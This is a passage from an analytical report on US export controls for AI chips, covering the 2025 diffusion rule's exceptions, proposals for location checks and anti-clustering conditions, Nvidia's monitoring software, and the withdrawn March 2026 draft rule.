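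*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) describes chips that normally run AI at full speed and slow down gradually when necessary, since a complete shutdown would disrupt other work on the same system. Slowing a chip could soften the penalty for an expired license, but it would not determine which chips can form a cluster.

Chipmakers would have more reason to build these features if doing so opened new markets. CNAS recommended that the Commerce Department promise companies better access to export markets if they added specified security features to their chips. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, published in the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook in 2025, proposed a higher export cap for chips with features that helped prevent smuggling or misuse. It urged BIS to set such conditions with future technology in mind, instead of treating the features of existing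 chips as fixed.

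## Exemptions for small purchases and monitoring after sale, 2025 to early 2026

The export cap that *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposed to change came from the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country, with several exceptions. Companies from 18 allies, such as Japan and Germany, could buy chips for use in those countries without a license if they signed a certificate. License applications for China and other countries under a US arms embargo still faced a presumption of denial. For the rest of the world, the main exception for small buyers was Low Processing Performance.

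### The exception for low processing performance

Under this exception, one buyer could receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million each calendar year, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s. Because the limit was on total computing power rather than the number of chips, a buyer could receive fewer of the newer, more powerful chips. At Nvidia's peak 4-bit speed, a GB300 has a TPP of 60,000, so the allowance would have covered 448 of them, enough to fill six racks. The March 2026 draft's limit of just under 1,000 chips would have allowed more than twice as many GB300s.

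The procedure was mostly paperwork:

1. The buyer certified that it had not used up its allowance for the year and would not pass the chips to prohibited users.
2. The exporter notified BIS before any shipment with a TPP of 3.2 million or more, about 200 H100s.
3. The exporter shipped directly to the company that would own the chips. It could not sell through a distributor.
4. Within 30 days of the shipment, the exporter sent BIS a copy of the certificate.
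5. A buyer that reached the annual limit had to tell BIS.

The exception did not require anyone to monitor the chips after the sale. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so its subsidiaries shared one allowance, but BIS relied on the buyer to name its parent truthfully.

The Bureau of Industry and Security described these quantities as well below what a developer needed to train the most advanced models. DeepSeek's V3, released a few weeks earlier, makes that doubtful, because at the efficiency DeepSeek reported, 1,700 H100s could have trained it in about 68 days. The allowance renewed every January, and the exception did not stop a buyer from linking one year's chips to the next year's.

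Larger buyers faced closer supervision. A data center operator outside the allied countries could apply to become a National Validated End User, which let it import far more chips without a license for each shipment. Its limit in each country started at a TPP of 633 million, about 40,000 H100s, and was to reach eight times that in 2027. Applicants had to describe how they could verify that the chips had not left the approved country, and BIS suggested measuring "ping times to nearby secure servers". Approved operators had to send BIS an inventory and a customer list twice a year and allow on-site inspections of their records.

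This duty to verify location was loosely defined. BIS asked applicants for an overview of their methods but didn't specify how precise the checks should be or how often operators should run them. The duty fell on the operator, whereas the March 2026 draft would have made the exporter responsible for monitoring.

The diffusion rule also added a question about clusters to Notified Advanced Computing, the exception for less powerful chips going to China. Exporters had to state whether the chips would join a cluster and, if so, the TPP of the completed cluster. BIS could use the answer to decide whether to allow the sale, but the exception required no technical measure to keep the cluster to the stated size.

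On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would rescind and replace it, according to WilmerHale's client note *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025). BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) mainly cited the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had put in a second tier. The announcement did not mention the exception for small purchases or the location checks.

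### Burga's proposal for conditional exports

Tao Burga, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, considered the small-purchase exception the weakest part of the diffusion rule. In the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, he argued that a smuggler could set up a shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars, then use the exception to buy 1,700 H100s, worth about $42.5 million. Other shell companies could do the same because the rule did not limit a country's total purchases under the exception.

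Burga proposed cutting the annual allowance to a TPP of 3.2 million, about 200 H100s, for buyers in countries where he saw a high risk of smuggling. These included India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand, along with countries that BIS already listed over national security or missile technology concerns. A buyer could still get the full allowance of about 1,700 H100s if the chips had a new "High Security" certification.

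The lower limit would make smuggling more laborious but not much more expensive. To get 17,000 H100s, a smuggler would need 85 shell companies instead of 10. The 85 companies would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, at a few thousand each, while the chips would cost $425 million. The extra companies would matter mainly because each would need its own order and certificate, which would give exporters and BIS more chances to notice a pattern.

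To certify a model of chip, its maker would have to satisfy BIS that the chip resisted tampering or revealed it, and had at least one of two kinds of security feature:

- **Oversight.** The exporter and BIS could check regularly, for example every month, that the chip had not moved to a forbidden destination. Chips with this feature could qualify 60 days after the rule came out.
- **Enforcement.** The chip would become much less useful for some prohibited purposes, especially training AI models with military uses. Burga listed fixed sets, limits on bandwidth and offline licensing as possible methods. Chips with such features could qualify after 10 months.

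Either kind would be enough, so a chipmaker could earn the larger allowance with location checks alone, and most probably would have. Burga believed that leading chips could already support location checks, but that hardware to enforce limits securely still needed development. The March 2026 draft was more demanding in this respect because it combined monitoring with a limit on clusters.

Burga argued that the proposal carried little risk because certified chips would get only the allowance that every chip already had. If someone defeated the security features, the controls would be no weaker than before. This argument depended on the diffusion rule staying in force. Once BIS stopped enforcing it, a non-Chinese company in Malaysia no longer needed a license for these chips, so a 200-chip allowance would have been a new restriction. The worldwide license requirement in the March 2026 draft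 would have made it possible again to offer an allowance in exchange for certification.

Burga cited a 2016 precedent, when BIS exempted sensitive data from some export restrictions if the sender encrypted it to a high standard. Major American cloud companies then built services that met the standard. The example supports his claim that an exemption can create demand for security features. It is weaker evidence that the features would work against smugglers, who have a reason to defeat the chip's controls that companies encrypting their own data don't have.

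### What an exporter can learn after a sale

An exporter has four main ways to monitor chips it no longer owns. It can check the customer and ask for reports, collect data from software on the customer's machines, obtain signed proof of identity from the chips, or estimate their location from the time a signal takes to reach them and return.

| Method | Location | Ownership | Workload | Links to other chips |
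|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks and reports | The address the customer gives, unless someone visits | The declared owner and parent company | What the customer says | The cluster the customer says it has |
| Data from installed software | A network address, which can mislead | The account that enrolled the chip | How hard the chip is working, but not on what | Traffic and faults on links that the software covers |
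| Signed proof of identity | None | None, but the exporter can look up the original buyer | None | None |
| Signal delay | A maximum distance from a known server | None | None | None |

Customer checks are the oldest method and the only one that directly addresses ownership. They work best before the sale, when the exporter can still refuse to ship. After the sale, reports are only as reliable as the customer, and even a visit shows only where the chips are that day, as in the Malaysian smuggling case.

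Installed software gives a more continuous view. A program on each server can collect data, called telemetry, on the chips' power use, temperature, activity and network traffic, and send it to the exporter. Telemetry might suggest what kind of work the chips are doing. A large training run tends to keep many chips busy at once and make them exchange data at regular intervals, while the load on chips that answer users' questions rises and falls with demand. But training a model to write poetry can look the same as training one to recognize military targets.

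Telemetry is the most useful of the four for detecting clusters, but it misses chips that don't run the monitoring software. If the owner of 900 monitored chips connected them to another 900 without the software, the exporter would receive data from only half the cluster. It might notice unusual traffic leaving the monitored half, but would need other information to identify what that half was connected to. The owner also controls the server that runs the software and could alter the software to send false data.

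Signed proof of identity, the remote attestation described earlier, is harder to fake because the key is inside the chip. It can confirm that the exporter is dealing with a particular genuine chip running approved firmware, but a smuggled chip is also genuine and would pass. To detect smuggling, the exporter could compare the proof with sales records and find, for instance, that a chip sold to a university is reporting from an unknown company's account. Even then, the exporter would have to rule out an ordinary resale or a rented server.

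### Location from signal delay

Signal delay limits how far away a chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. A secure version of the check has four steps:

1. A server in a known place sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which confirms that this chip answered.
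4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, or 200 kilometers per millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A 10-millisecond round trip over fiber therefore means the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign. A cheater could send the signal by microwave, which travels through air about 50 percent faster than light does through fiber, so a strict limit for 10 milliseconds would be 1,500 kilometers.

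If the server is in Singapore, a 10-millisecond reply rules out a chip in a Chinese data center even by the stricter calculation, because Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is nearly 2,000 kilometers away. A server in Hanoi would need a much faster reply, because the Chinese border is less than 150 kilometers away. Assuming the signal went through fiber, only a round trip of about 1.4 milliseconds or less would rule out a chip across the border. A chip in Ho Chi Minh City could not reply that quickly, so the exporter would need another server in southern Vietnam.

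Without the signature, a smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer for a chip in China. The signature would force that computer to forward each random number to China and wait for the reply, which would add delay. The smuggler could get around this by extracting the chip's key, but would have to do so for every chip.

A slow reply may mean that the chip has moved or only that the network is busy. An owner can also disconnect a chip from the internet, which Burga concedes is comparatively easy. He argues that a missing signal is itself a warning and would help BIS decide where to look. That is reasonable if most chips respond reliably, but chips also stop responding when they fail, when an operator repairs a rack, or when a customer keeps its network offline for security. Someone would have to investigate these cases, and Burga describes BIS as short of money and staff.

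Even a perfect location check would not show who was using the chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia without moving any hardware, and the signal delay would be the same as for a Malaysian user.

### Nvidia's fleet-monitoring software

Nvidia announced software in December 2025 that could do much of this monitoring, although it presented the product as a tool for data center operators. If a customer chooses to install it, a program on each server sends data to a website hosted by Nvidia, where the customer can see the condition of all its chips. Nvidia says the service tracks power use, activity, memory bandwidth, errors and the health of the interconnect, among other things. The program can only read data, not change how the chips work, so it could report on a cluster but could not stop a customer from building one.

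PC Guide, citing Reuters, reported that the software could estimate a chip's location by timing communication between the chip and Nvidia's servers, and that the results were about as accurate as a location derived from an internet address. Nvidia's announcement doesn't mention this method. Nvidia told Wccftech that the feature indicates the country in which a chip is operating, and that the company had demonstrated the technology privately before offering it to customers.

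By May 2026 the service was generally available, free of charge, as Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia described an additional integrity check that uses remote attestation and runs daily or on request. The program sends the chip's signed measurements to an Nvidia service, which compares them with the values Nvidia expects and returns a pass or a fail.

The service monitors three generations of chips, but the integrity check works only on the two newest, Blackwell (which includes the GB300) and Vera Rubin. For the older Hopper chips, the H100 and H200, the service can collect telemetry but cannot give the same signed proof. The signature covers only the chip's own measurements, so it does not prove that the monitoring program on the server is unaltered. Nvidia has, however, published the program's source code so that customers can check what it collects.

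Tom's Hardware pointed out that making the software optional may limit its value against smugglers, who can leave it off. If the exporter had to monitor its chips as a condition of the sale, a chip that never reported would be evidence of a possible violation, whereas now it means only that the customer declined a free service. Nvidia already had most of the software it would have needed to meet such a condition, but its customers were not obliged to run it.

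### The argument over built-in controls

Nvidia had objected much more strongly to controls that customers could not remove. PC Gamer reported that in the summer of 2025, after the US lifted restrictions on the H20, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain whether the chip contained a backdoor, a hidden means of access. Chinese regulators were worried about "tracking and positioning", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The regulators also alleged that Nvidia's chips contained kill switches, which would let someone disable them remotely, according to heise online's *Nvidia's response to China*.

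Nvidia replied in August with a post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., in English and Chinese. It denied China's allegations, and it also urged American policymakers not to require such features, at a time when Congress was considering mandatory location checks in the Chip Security Act. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* makes three main arguments:

- A built-in control creates a single point of failure. Hospitals, air traffic systems and many other services use Nvidia's chips, and a hacker who gained access to a kill switch could disable them.
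- The US government tried something similar in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which encrypted communications but let the government obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws, and the existence of government access reduced users' trust.
- Features such as "find my phone" are not a precedent, because they are optional software that the user controls.

The first argument is strong against remote shutdown. If one key could stop every chip, a hostile government would have a strong reason to steal it. The argument applies partly to offline licensing, since an attacker who blocked new licenses could eventually stop chips from working. It is much weaker against a location check, because a chip that answers a timed signal doesn't let the sender turn it off. A fixed set would not need a remote control either, though it would still be a restriction that the owner could never remove.

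The comparison with the Clipper chip has a similar limit. With Clipper, the government wanted access to the content of private communications, while a location check reveals only roughly where a chip is. Burga says signal delay can locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of miles without transmitting private information. Telemetry reveals more, because a competitor or a government could learn something about a company's business from a record of when its chips are busy, even without seeing its data.

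Burga and Nvidia also disagree about what drives foreign customers away. Nvidia blames the suspicion that someone else can control the chip. Burga thinks broad export bans do more damage, because they force customers in many countries to look for other suppliers. He would let chipmakers decide whether to add new security features in return for easier exports, but he considers mandatory location checks reasonable because he believes existing chips can perform them.

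China's questioning of Nvidia partly supports the company's concern, since China began it without any public proof that the H20 could track its users. But China is a poor guide to how other buyers would react, because it was the main target of the US controls and had its own chip industry to promote. A university in Chile or a bank in Poland might accept a location check if it meant getting chips without a license. Neither side estimated how many such customers would accept and how many would buy elsewhere.

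### The January 2026 rule on H200 sales

When BIS allowed case-by-case review of H200 sales to China in January 2026, it relied on the older methods. To qualify, an exporter had to provide nine certifications (Federal Register, 2026). Several protected US customers by requiring the exporter to show that the sales would not delay their orders or divert manufacturing capacity from them, and that China and Macau would receive no more than half as much computing power from that product as US customers had.

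Other certifications concerned the Chinese customer. The exporter had to confirm that the chips were not for military use, describe the building's security, and report how the customer would screen remote users. If the customer planned to rent out computing power, the exporter had to list any intended remote users from China, Russia and five other countries. It also had to verify that the customer would get BIS's permission before transferring models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application.

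The only technical check took place before the chips left the US. An independent American laboratory had to test a sample from each shipment and confirm its performance, including its TPP, memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth. BIS set upper limits on TPP and memory bandwidth, but the laboratory checked only that interconnect bandwidth was no higher than the exporter had stated. The rule did not limit how many chips a customer could link.

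None of the nine certifications required telemetry, signed proof of identity or location checks after delivery. BIS said it would routinely check the accuracy of the certifications by any method it considered appropriate, so it could ask for such evidence. But a promise not to transfer a model is hard to verify from outside, because a model with 70 billion parameters fits on a portable drive and copying it would leave no trace in the chips' location or firmware.

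The rule also set no fixed limit on these sales. If US customers had bought 500,000 H200s, BIS could have approved up to 250,000 for China and Macau. Seven weeks later, Reuters reported on the draft, which would have required monitoring even for small installations in friendly countries. The difference makes more sense if the draft's exemption was a license exception. BIS reviews each H200 application before the sale, but a license exception would skip that review, leaving monitoring as one of the few ways to catch a bad sale.

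## What was reported of the March 2026 draft, and its withdrawal

On February 26, 2026, BIS sent a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that reviews federal rules before agencies publish them. The regulation blog Chemical Facility Security News reported in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) that BIS submitted it as a final rule. According to the government's agenda of planned rules, BIS would rescind parts of the AI diffusion rule and issue "a more streamlined framework" for sending American AI technology abroad.

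Bloomberg was the first to describe the draft's contents, on March 5, citing people familiar with the matter. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026), companies would have to seek permission for almost all exports of AI accelerators, though officials might still change the rule substantially or shelve it.

Reuters followed the same day with a report based on a document its reporters had seen. Its first, shorter story, *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* by Alper and Nellis, mentioned only investments and security guarantees for large purchases. A longer version, also dated March 5, included the monitoring and anti-clustering conditions.

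Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* cited a source familiar with the draft, who said it was 129 pages long, was the sixth version BIS had written, and had gone to OMB the week before. OMB had until the following Thursday, apparently March 12, to return the results of a review by other agencies.

The evidence for both conditions is therefore one document that two reporters saw. Reuters did not publish it or say which of the six versions it was. If it was an early one, BIS could have changed the conditions before sending the draft to OMB.

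### The size tiers

The draft's demands grew with the number of chips. Alper and Nellis took their tiers from the document, while Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* described a similar structure with some different details:

| Number of chips | Alper and Nellis (Reuters) | Tom's Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | Could need a license, with an exemption if the exporter monitors the chips and the recipient agrees to anti-clustering software | Expedited approval |
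| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government | Approval before applying for a license, disclosure of business activities, possible inspections |
| Up to 200,000 | Could also require visits from US export control officials | The same as for up to 100,000 |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in US AI data centers or security guarantees | Investment in US AI infrastructure, with security assurances agreed between governments |

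The upper tiers drew on deals the administration had already made. Alper and Nellis reported that Saudi Arabia had given government assurances to get advanced chips. Tom's Hardware reported that the United Arab Emirates had agreed to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own infrastructure, and calculated that the same terms would double the cost of chips for buyers elsewhere. The largest projects would have needed hundreds of megawatts, since 200,000 GB300s draw about 424 megawatts.

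The reports differ on whether the largest buyers could choose between investment and security guarantees. Reuters joined the two with "or", but Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), an analysis of the press reports, treated both as compulsory.

The difference between an exemption and an expedited approval matters more to small buyers. An exemption would let the exporter ship without applying to BIS, while an expedited approval would still require an application and a wait, though a shorter one. The draft may have offered both, which would reconcile the two accounts, but no report confirms this. A small buyer could then have used the exemption by accepting monitoring and the software, or refused both conditions and waited for the quicker license review.

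The reports also differ on how chips would be counted. Reuters applied the limit to "installations" and Tom's Hardware applied it to shipments. Suppose a company already had 900 chips in a data center and ordered 900 more. A limit on shipments would allow the second order, but a limit on installations would block it because the site would then hold 1,800. Bloomberg suggested a third basis, the end user. *US withdraws draft rule calling for global AI chip permits* (Eastland, 2026) says approvals would have depended partly on how much computing power each end user wanted. If BIS counted chips by user, the company could not avoid the limit by putting the second 900 in another building.

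It is also uncertain whether every chip counted equally. Reuters referred only to chips, while Fudan University's analysts described the limit as fewer than 1,000 GB300s or the equivalent in computing capacity. If BIS measured equivalence by TPP, a buyer could have had about 3,800 H100s instead of 999 GB300s. A simple count would have been easier to check but would have favored the newest hardware.

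The draft would not have changed the rules for blacklisted countries such as Russia, which already could not obtain these chips, so the exemption was for buyers elsewhere. It also contained nothing about model weights, the trained parameters of an AI model, although the diffusion rule had restricted exports of some weights. Under the draft as Reuters described it, a buyer's software would have limited how its chips were linked, but not where the buyer could send a model trained on them.

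### What the exporter had to monitor

According to Alper and Nellis, an exporter "such as Nvidia or Advanced Micro Devices would have to monitor them". "Them" most naturally refers to the chips, because the recipient is mentioned only afterwards and in the singular. TrendForce, a market research firm based in Taiwan, also read it that way and described the condition as a duty to monitor the chips after export.

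Monitoring chips is different from monitoring their buyers, and probably harder, but people often describe the condition as a duty to monitor buyers. For example, if a university had three racks holding 216 GB300s, Nvidia might monitor the university by asking for a letter each year confirming that it still had the racks and used them for research. To monitor the chips, Nvidia would need information about each one, such as its serial number and location, from an inspector or from the chips themselves.

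The difference would be greater if the university sold one of the racks. An exporter that had to monitor the chips would need to follow those 72 GPUs to their new owner, who might have no contract with Nvidia and no reason to cooperate. If the exporter had to monitor only its customer, it could note the sale and perhaps report it. Requiring exporters to monitor the chips would have been much more useful to BIS, because smugglers move chips through resales and shell companies.

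The word "exporter" also raises a practical problem. Reuters gave Nvidia and AMD as examples, but server makers and distributors export AI chips too. If the duty had fallen on whoever shipped the goods, a distributor might have had to monitor chips whose firmware it could not read or change. It would then have depended on the chipmaker for the data and on the customer for permission to collect it.

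### What counted as a cluster

The recipient would have had to agree to use software that, in Reuters' words, "would not allow the chips to be linked to other chips" to form a cluster. Earlier versions of the story said a "larger" cluster. The fullest version omits "larger" and explains "cluster" as the industry's term for large groups of chips. TrendForce, citing Reuters, wrote of "large-scale clusters".

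The missing word matters because the 72 GPUs in a GB300 rack are already linked, and 999 GPUs would fill almost fourteen racks. For a buyer of that size, the condition could have meant at least three things:

- The software could have blocked every link, leaving 999 separate chips. This is the most literal reading if any linked group counts as a cluster, but few customers would have bought a rack on those terms.
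- It could have allowed groups up to a certain size. With a limit of one rack, the buyer would have had fourteen separate groups, the last of them with 63 chips.
- It could have let all 999 chips work together but stopped them from joining any chips outside the installation.

The word "larger" fits the last reading best because it implies that the exempted chips already formed a cluster, which the software would keep from growing. The phrase "other chips" and the likely purpose of the condition also support this reading. Without the condition, someone who wanted about 10,000 chips could have arranged ten exempt purchases of 999 each through different companies and then connected the chips. The 2025 exception for small purchases had not restricted such connections.

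Reuters explained the term as "large groups of chips", which supports the middle reading instead because it suggests that small groups were acceptable. The draft may also have combined the two, with a numerical limit that happened to match the size of the exemption.

The wording is limited evidence, because Alper and Nellis were summarizing a regulation for general readers and an editor may have cut "larger" to save space. BIS rules usually define such terms at length, as the 2022 rule did for supercomputers, so the draft may well have contained a definition that was never made public. Blocking every link is the least plausible of the three readings because it would have defeated the purpose of an exemption meant for useful installations. The evidence does not settle which of the other two is right, though the wording and the exemption's purpose both favor a limit on outside connections.

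TrendForce also made the recipient's duty sound stricter than Reuters had. It wrote that buyers "would be required to run software", whereas Reuters wrote that they would have to agree to use it. A customer could agree in good faith, install the software, and remove it a year later when it bought more racks. The exporter would then have had to notice the removal, which may be why the draft paired the two conditions, though Reuters did not connect them in this way.

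### Points that no report settles

The published accounts leave out most of what a company would have needed to know in order to comply:

- No report explains what the exporter had to monitor about the chips. Their location, their owner, the work they were doing and their links to other chips are all possible, and each would need different data.
- No report gives a period. A duty lasting one year would have ended while the chips were still valuable. A duty lasting for the life of the chips would have continued through resales, and perhaps after the exporter had stopped supporting the product.
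- No report identifies who would supply the software. It could have been the chipmaker, the company that built the servers, an independent vendor or the customer. Nor is it clear whether BIS would have had to approve a program before anyone could rely on it.
- No report states the size of the barred cluster, or whether the software had to treat two exempt installations with the same owner as separate.
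- No report mentions a penalty, or explains who would have been responsible if the software failed. A customer might have used it exactly as agreed and still ended up with linked chips because of a bug.

Existing law might have filled the last gap. If the exemption was a license exception, breaking its terms would have violated the EAR, and the existing penalties would have applied. Analysts at Fudan University also pointed to General Prohibition 10, an EAR provision that bars anyone who knows of a violation involving a controlled item from taking part in transactions involving that item. They noted that it can apply to companies that service the chips as well as those that use them.

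Nvidia can currently sell a chip and never learn that someone has smuggled it. The monitoring required by the draft might have revealed the smuggling, and this provision would then generally have required Nvidia to refuse repairs and support for the chip. Exporters would therefore have had a reason to collect as little information as the condition allowed, so BIS would have needed to specify the minimum.

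### Reactions to the rule and to the conditions

Nearly all the public comments were about the rule as a whole. The White House official who spoke to Axios said that it "does not reflect what President Trump has said on export controls" or the administration's wish to promote exports of American AI. A second official called it a "very, very early set of ideas".

That description is hard to reconcile with a sixth version that BIS had submitted as a final rule. Axios also reported that a draft can't leave the department without Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's signature, so he had presumably signed this one. The other agencies could still have demanded large changes, but Commerce had evidently finished a proposal it was prepared to put forward.

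On March 5, the Commerce Department replied on X to the reports. In the statement, which Tom's Hardware quoted, the department confirmed that officials were discussing how to formalize the approach of the Middle East deals. It said it would not bring back the diffusion rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". The department did not mention the reported conditions for small installations.

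An industry source told Axios the opposite, that the draft was essentially "diffusion 2.0". The comparison is fair in that both rules would have required licenses worldwide and set different terms for different amounts of computing power. The draft was stricter for buyers in allied countries. A Japanese university could have bought a rack under the diffusion rule after signing a certificate, but under the draft it would have needed either a license or an exporter willing to monitor the rack, along with software to restrict its connections. The draft was looser on model weights, which it did not cover.

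Tom's Hardware also judged that parts of the draft would have been more burdensome than the diffusion rule. Investors seem to have disliked it too. Fudan University's analysts, citing the Financial Times, reported that Nvidia's shares fell 1.7 percent and AMD's 2 percent on March 5. Shareholders were probably more worried about a general license requirement than about the terms for small installations. Nvidia and AMD, the two firms most likely to have had to do the monitoring, did not immediately answer Reuters' requests for comment, so they gave no public view of whether they could do it.

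Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration who now works at the Institute for Progress, told Reuters that the rule could help the government deal with the diversion of chips to China and make the largest AI supercomputers more secure. But he considered the license requirements "overly broad" and feared that the administration meant to use them as leverage over allies. The monitoring condition could have helped detect diversion, but Khan was commenting on the rule as a whole, and Reuters quoted nothing from him on monitoring or the anti-clustering software.

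The analysts at Fudan University came closest to discussing the conditions. In their March 24 article, they reasoned that the exemption would most likely have been a license exception with strict requirements. Based on existing BIS guidance, they expected exporters to check whether a customer had been in business before October 2022, where its money came from, and whether its ultimate owner had ties to an embargoed country such as China.

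They then suggested that the US "may require" monitoring of the 1,000 chips throughout their lives. They inferred this from the location checks in the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress had introduced in May 2025, rather than from the document that Reuters saw. They argued that if BIS made such checks a condition of the exemption, American regulators could trace where research institutions in Europe and Asia kept their servers and whether the chips were running.

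The analysts' account agrees with Reuters that the draft involved monitoring, but it is not independent evidence of what the monitoring would have covered. The act was a separate effort in Congress, and BIS could have written a condition unrelated to location. Later in the article, the analysts less cautiously described the lowest tier as "monitoring flows through technical means", as if the draft had established this.

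Their political objection does not depend on the technical details. They argued that the exemption appeared to make small purchases easier but would have brought scattered, minor users of computing power under American regulation. A university with one rack would indeed have taken on a continuing obligation to a foreign company, and indirectly to a foreign government. Whether that was worse than applying for a license would have depended on what data was collected and how long a license took, and the reports give neither. For the small tier, they mainly discuss background checks and monitoring, and do not discuss the anti-clustering software, which would have restricted what the university could do with its own equipment.

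### The withdrawal

On Friday, March 13, OMB updated its website to show that the review had ended and Commerce had withdrawn the rule. This was the day after the review deadline that Axios had apparently described. BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls* reports that the entry marks the rule as "Withdrawn", leaves the publication date blank and gives no explanation.

The withdrawal changed no legal requirement, because neither the limit of 1,000 chips nor the two conditions attached to it had ever been in force. But the draft rule was also supposed to rescind the diffusion rule, so the diffusion rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, as GAO confirmed in May.

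An unnamed US official played down the withdrawal, telling Freifeld that "This supposed rule was always a draft and remains a draft" and that all the discussions in earlier reports had been preliminary. The statement did not explain why Commerce had sent the draft for review and then withdrawn it after 15 days.

A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration about how to lead the world in AI while protecting national security. This fits the White House official's earlier objection in Axios, but the former official was giving an opinion about a decision made by others. An earlier version of the Reuters story, Freifeld's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (2026), suggests another difficulty. People familiar with the draft said it seemed quite burdensome, the same complaint Commerce had made about the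 rule it was trying to replace.

Either account would explain the decision without reference to small installations. Commerce itself gave no reason, and none of the reported objections from officials or industry mentioned monitoring chips or the software to prevent clustering.

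## How anti-clustering software could have worked, and how it differs from hardware controls

No public source describes the software that the draft had in mind. Alper and Nellis report only what it had to achieve, which was to keep the exempted chips from joining others in a cluster. Vendors' technical documentation and earlier research suggest five forms that the condition could have taken, from weakest to strongest:

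| Form | What it would check | Who could change it | Could existing chips get it by update? | How the exporter would learn of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written promise | Nothing | Anyone who runs the chips | No update needed | Reports, visits or tips |
| Settings in cluster-management software | Which devices may exchange data over a network | The customer's network administrator | Yes, the settings already exist | Network records, if the customer sends them |
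| Limit in the driver | Which chips a server is trying to use together | Anyone who controls the server | Yes, but the customer could keep the old driver | Telemetry that includes the driver version |
| Signed firmware | The identity of other devices, or the speed of a connection | Whoever holds the vendor's signing key | Probably | A signed report of the wrong firmware |
| Limit anchored in a root of trust | Whether every device belongs to the group | Whoever controls the protected keys, if anyone | Only in part | Signed reports, or chips that stop working |

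Suppose a university buys 500 GB300s and, a year later, 600 more. The first order fills seven racks except for one tray of four GPUs, and the second fills eight and a third racks. Each order is under 1,000 chips, but the total is 1,100. Suppose also that the exemption counted each order separately, and that each order's chips could work as one cluster but could not link to the other's. (If the exemption counted the whole installation, the second order would need a license.) The five forms differ in what would happen if the university then tried to join the two groups.

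### A written promise

In the weakest form, the university would sign a written promise to use suitable software, and nobody would specify or inspect the software. Export rules already rely on such promises, though usually backed by more evidence. The January 2026 rule on sales to China effectively requires recipients to adopt a compliance framework and demonstrate it to the US government's satisfaction, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

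The university might break its promise by accident. An engineer who joined after the first purchase could connect the new racks to the old ones because that is the normal way to install them. Nvidia would find out only if the university told it or a visitor noticed the cables.

Some buyers also break such terms on purpose when it saves them money. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes customers who bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming GPUs and connected them to train AI, in breach of the company's terms of service. Buyers would have more reason to keep a promise made under export law, since a breach could bring penalties and end future purchases. Those consequences would matter much more to a university with a reputation and a budget for more chips than to a shell company.

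### Settings in cluster-management software

Nvidia already sells software that can divide a cluster into groups. In an InfiniBand network, a central program called the subnet manager assigns partition keys to every port. A device discards any data with an invalid key, and the switches can also enforce the division. The university could give one key to the ports of its first 500 chips and a different key to those of the other 600. Nvidia's network manager puts every port in one shared partition by default, so the university would have to set up the division deliberately.

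This separation is quite strong against ordinary users. Servers cannot choose their own partitions, and changing a port's settings requires a management key that only the subnet manager and the network hardware hold, as Nvidia explains. So a student with full control of one server could not connect the two groups. The same software can restrict the network to a list of approved devices, much as a fixed set would.

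But Nvidia built these features for cloud companies that need to keep their customers apart. The cloud company runs the network, and the customers cannot access its controls. Under the draft rule, the customer would usually run its own network, so the university's administrator would hold the management key and could put all 1,100 ports in one partition with a few commands.

Automatic checks would catch some mistakes. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Partitioning* describes a monitor that compares the actual partitions with the intended ones, every 60 seconds by default. If someone manually adds a port to a partition that the monitor manages, the monitor removes it. It also counts machines in the wrong partitions. But the administrator sets the intended partitions, so the monitor would not flag partitions that the administrator merged on purpose.

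NVLink, the fast network inside each rack, has its own partitions. An administrator can create and delete them, but no partition can extend beyond one group of 72 GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management*. If the draft had allowed clusters of one rack, NVLink would have needed no new limit. If it had required 999 chips to be kept separate from each other, an administrator could have given each GPU its own partition. The previous model, the GB200, allows as many occupied partitions as there are GPUs, according to a guide to it, and the GB300 supports the same kind of partition.

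NVLink partitions do not isolate the other networks in a data center, so the university would need separate settings for InfiniBand or Ethernet. To change the NVLink partitions, the administrator also has to pause jobs and reset the GPUs. Those resets might show up in an exporter's telemetry, but moving an InfiniBand port between partitions could be much harder to notice.

### A limit in the driver

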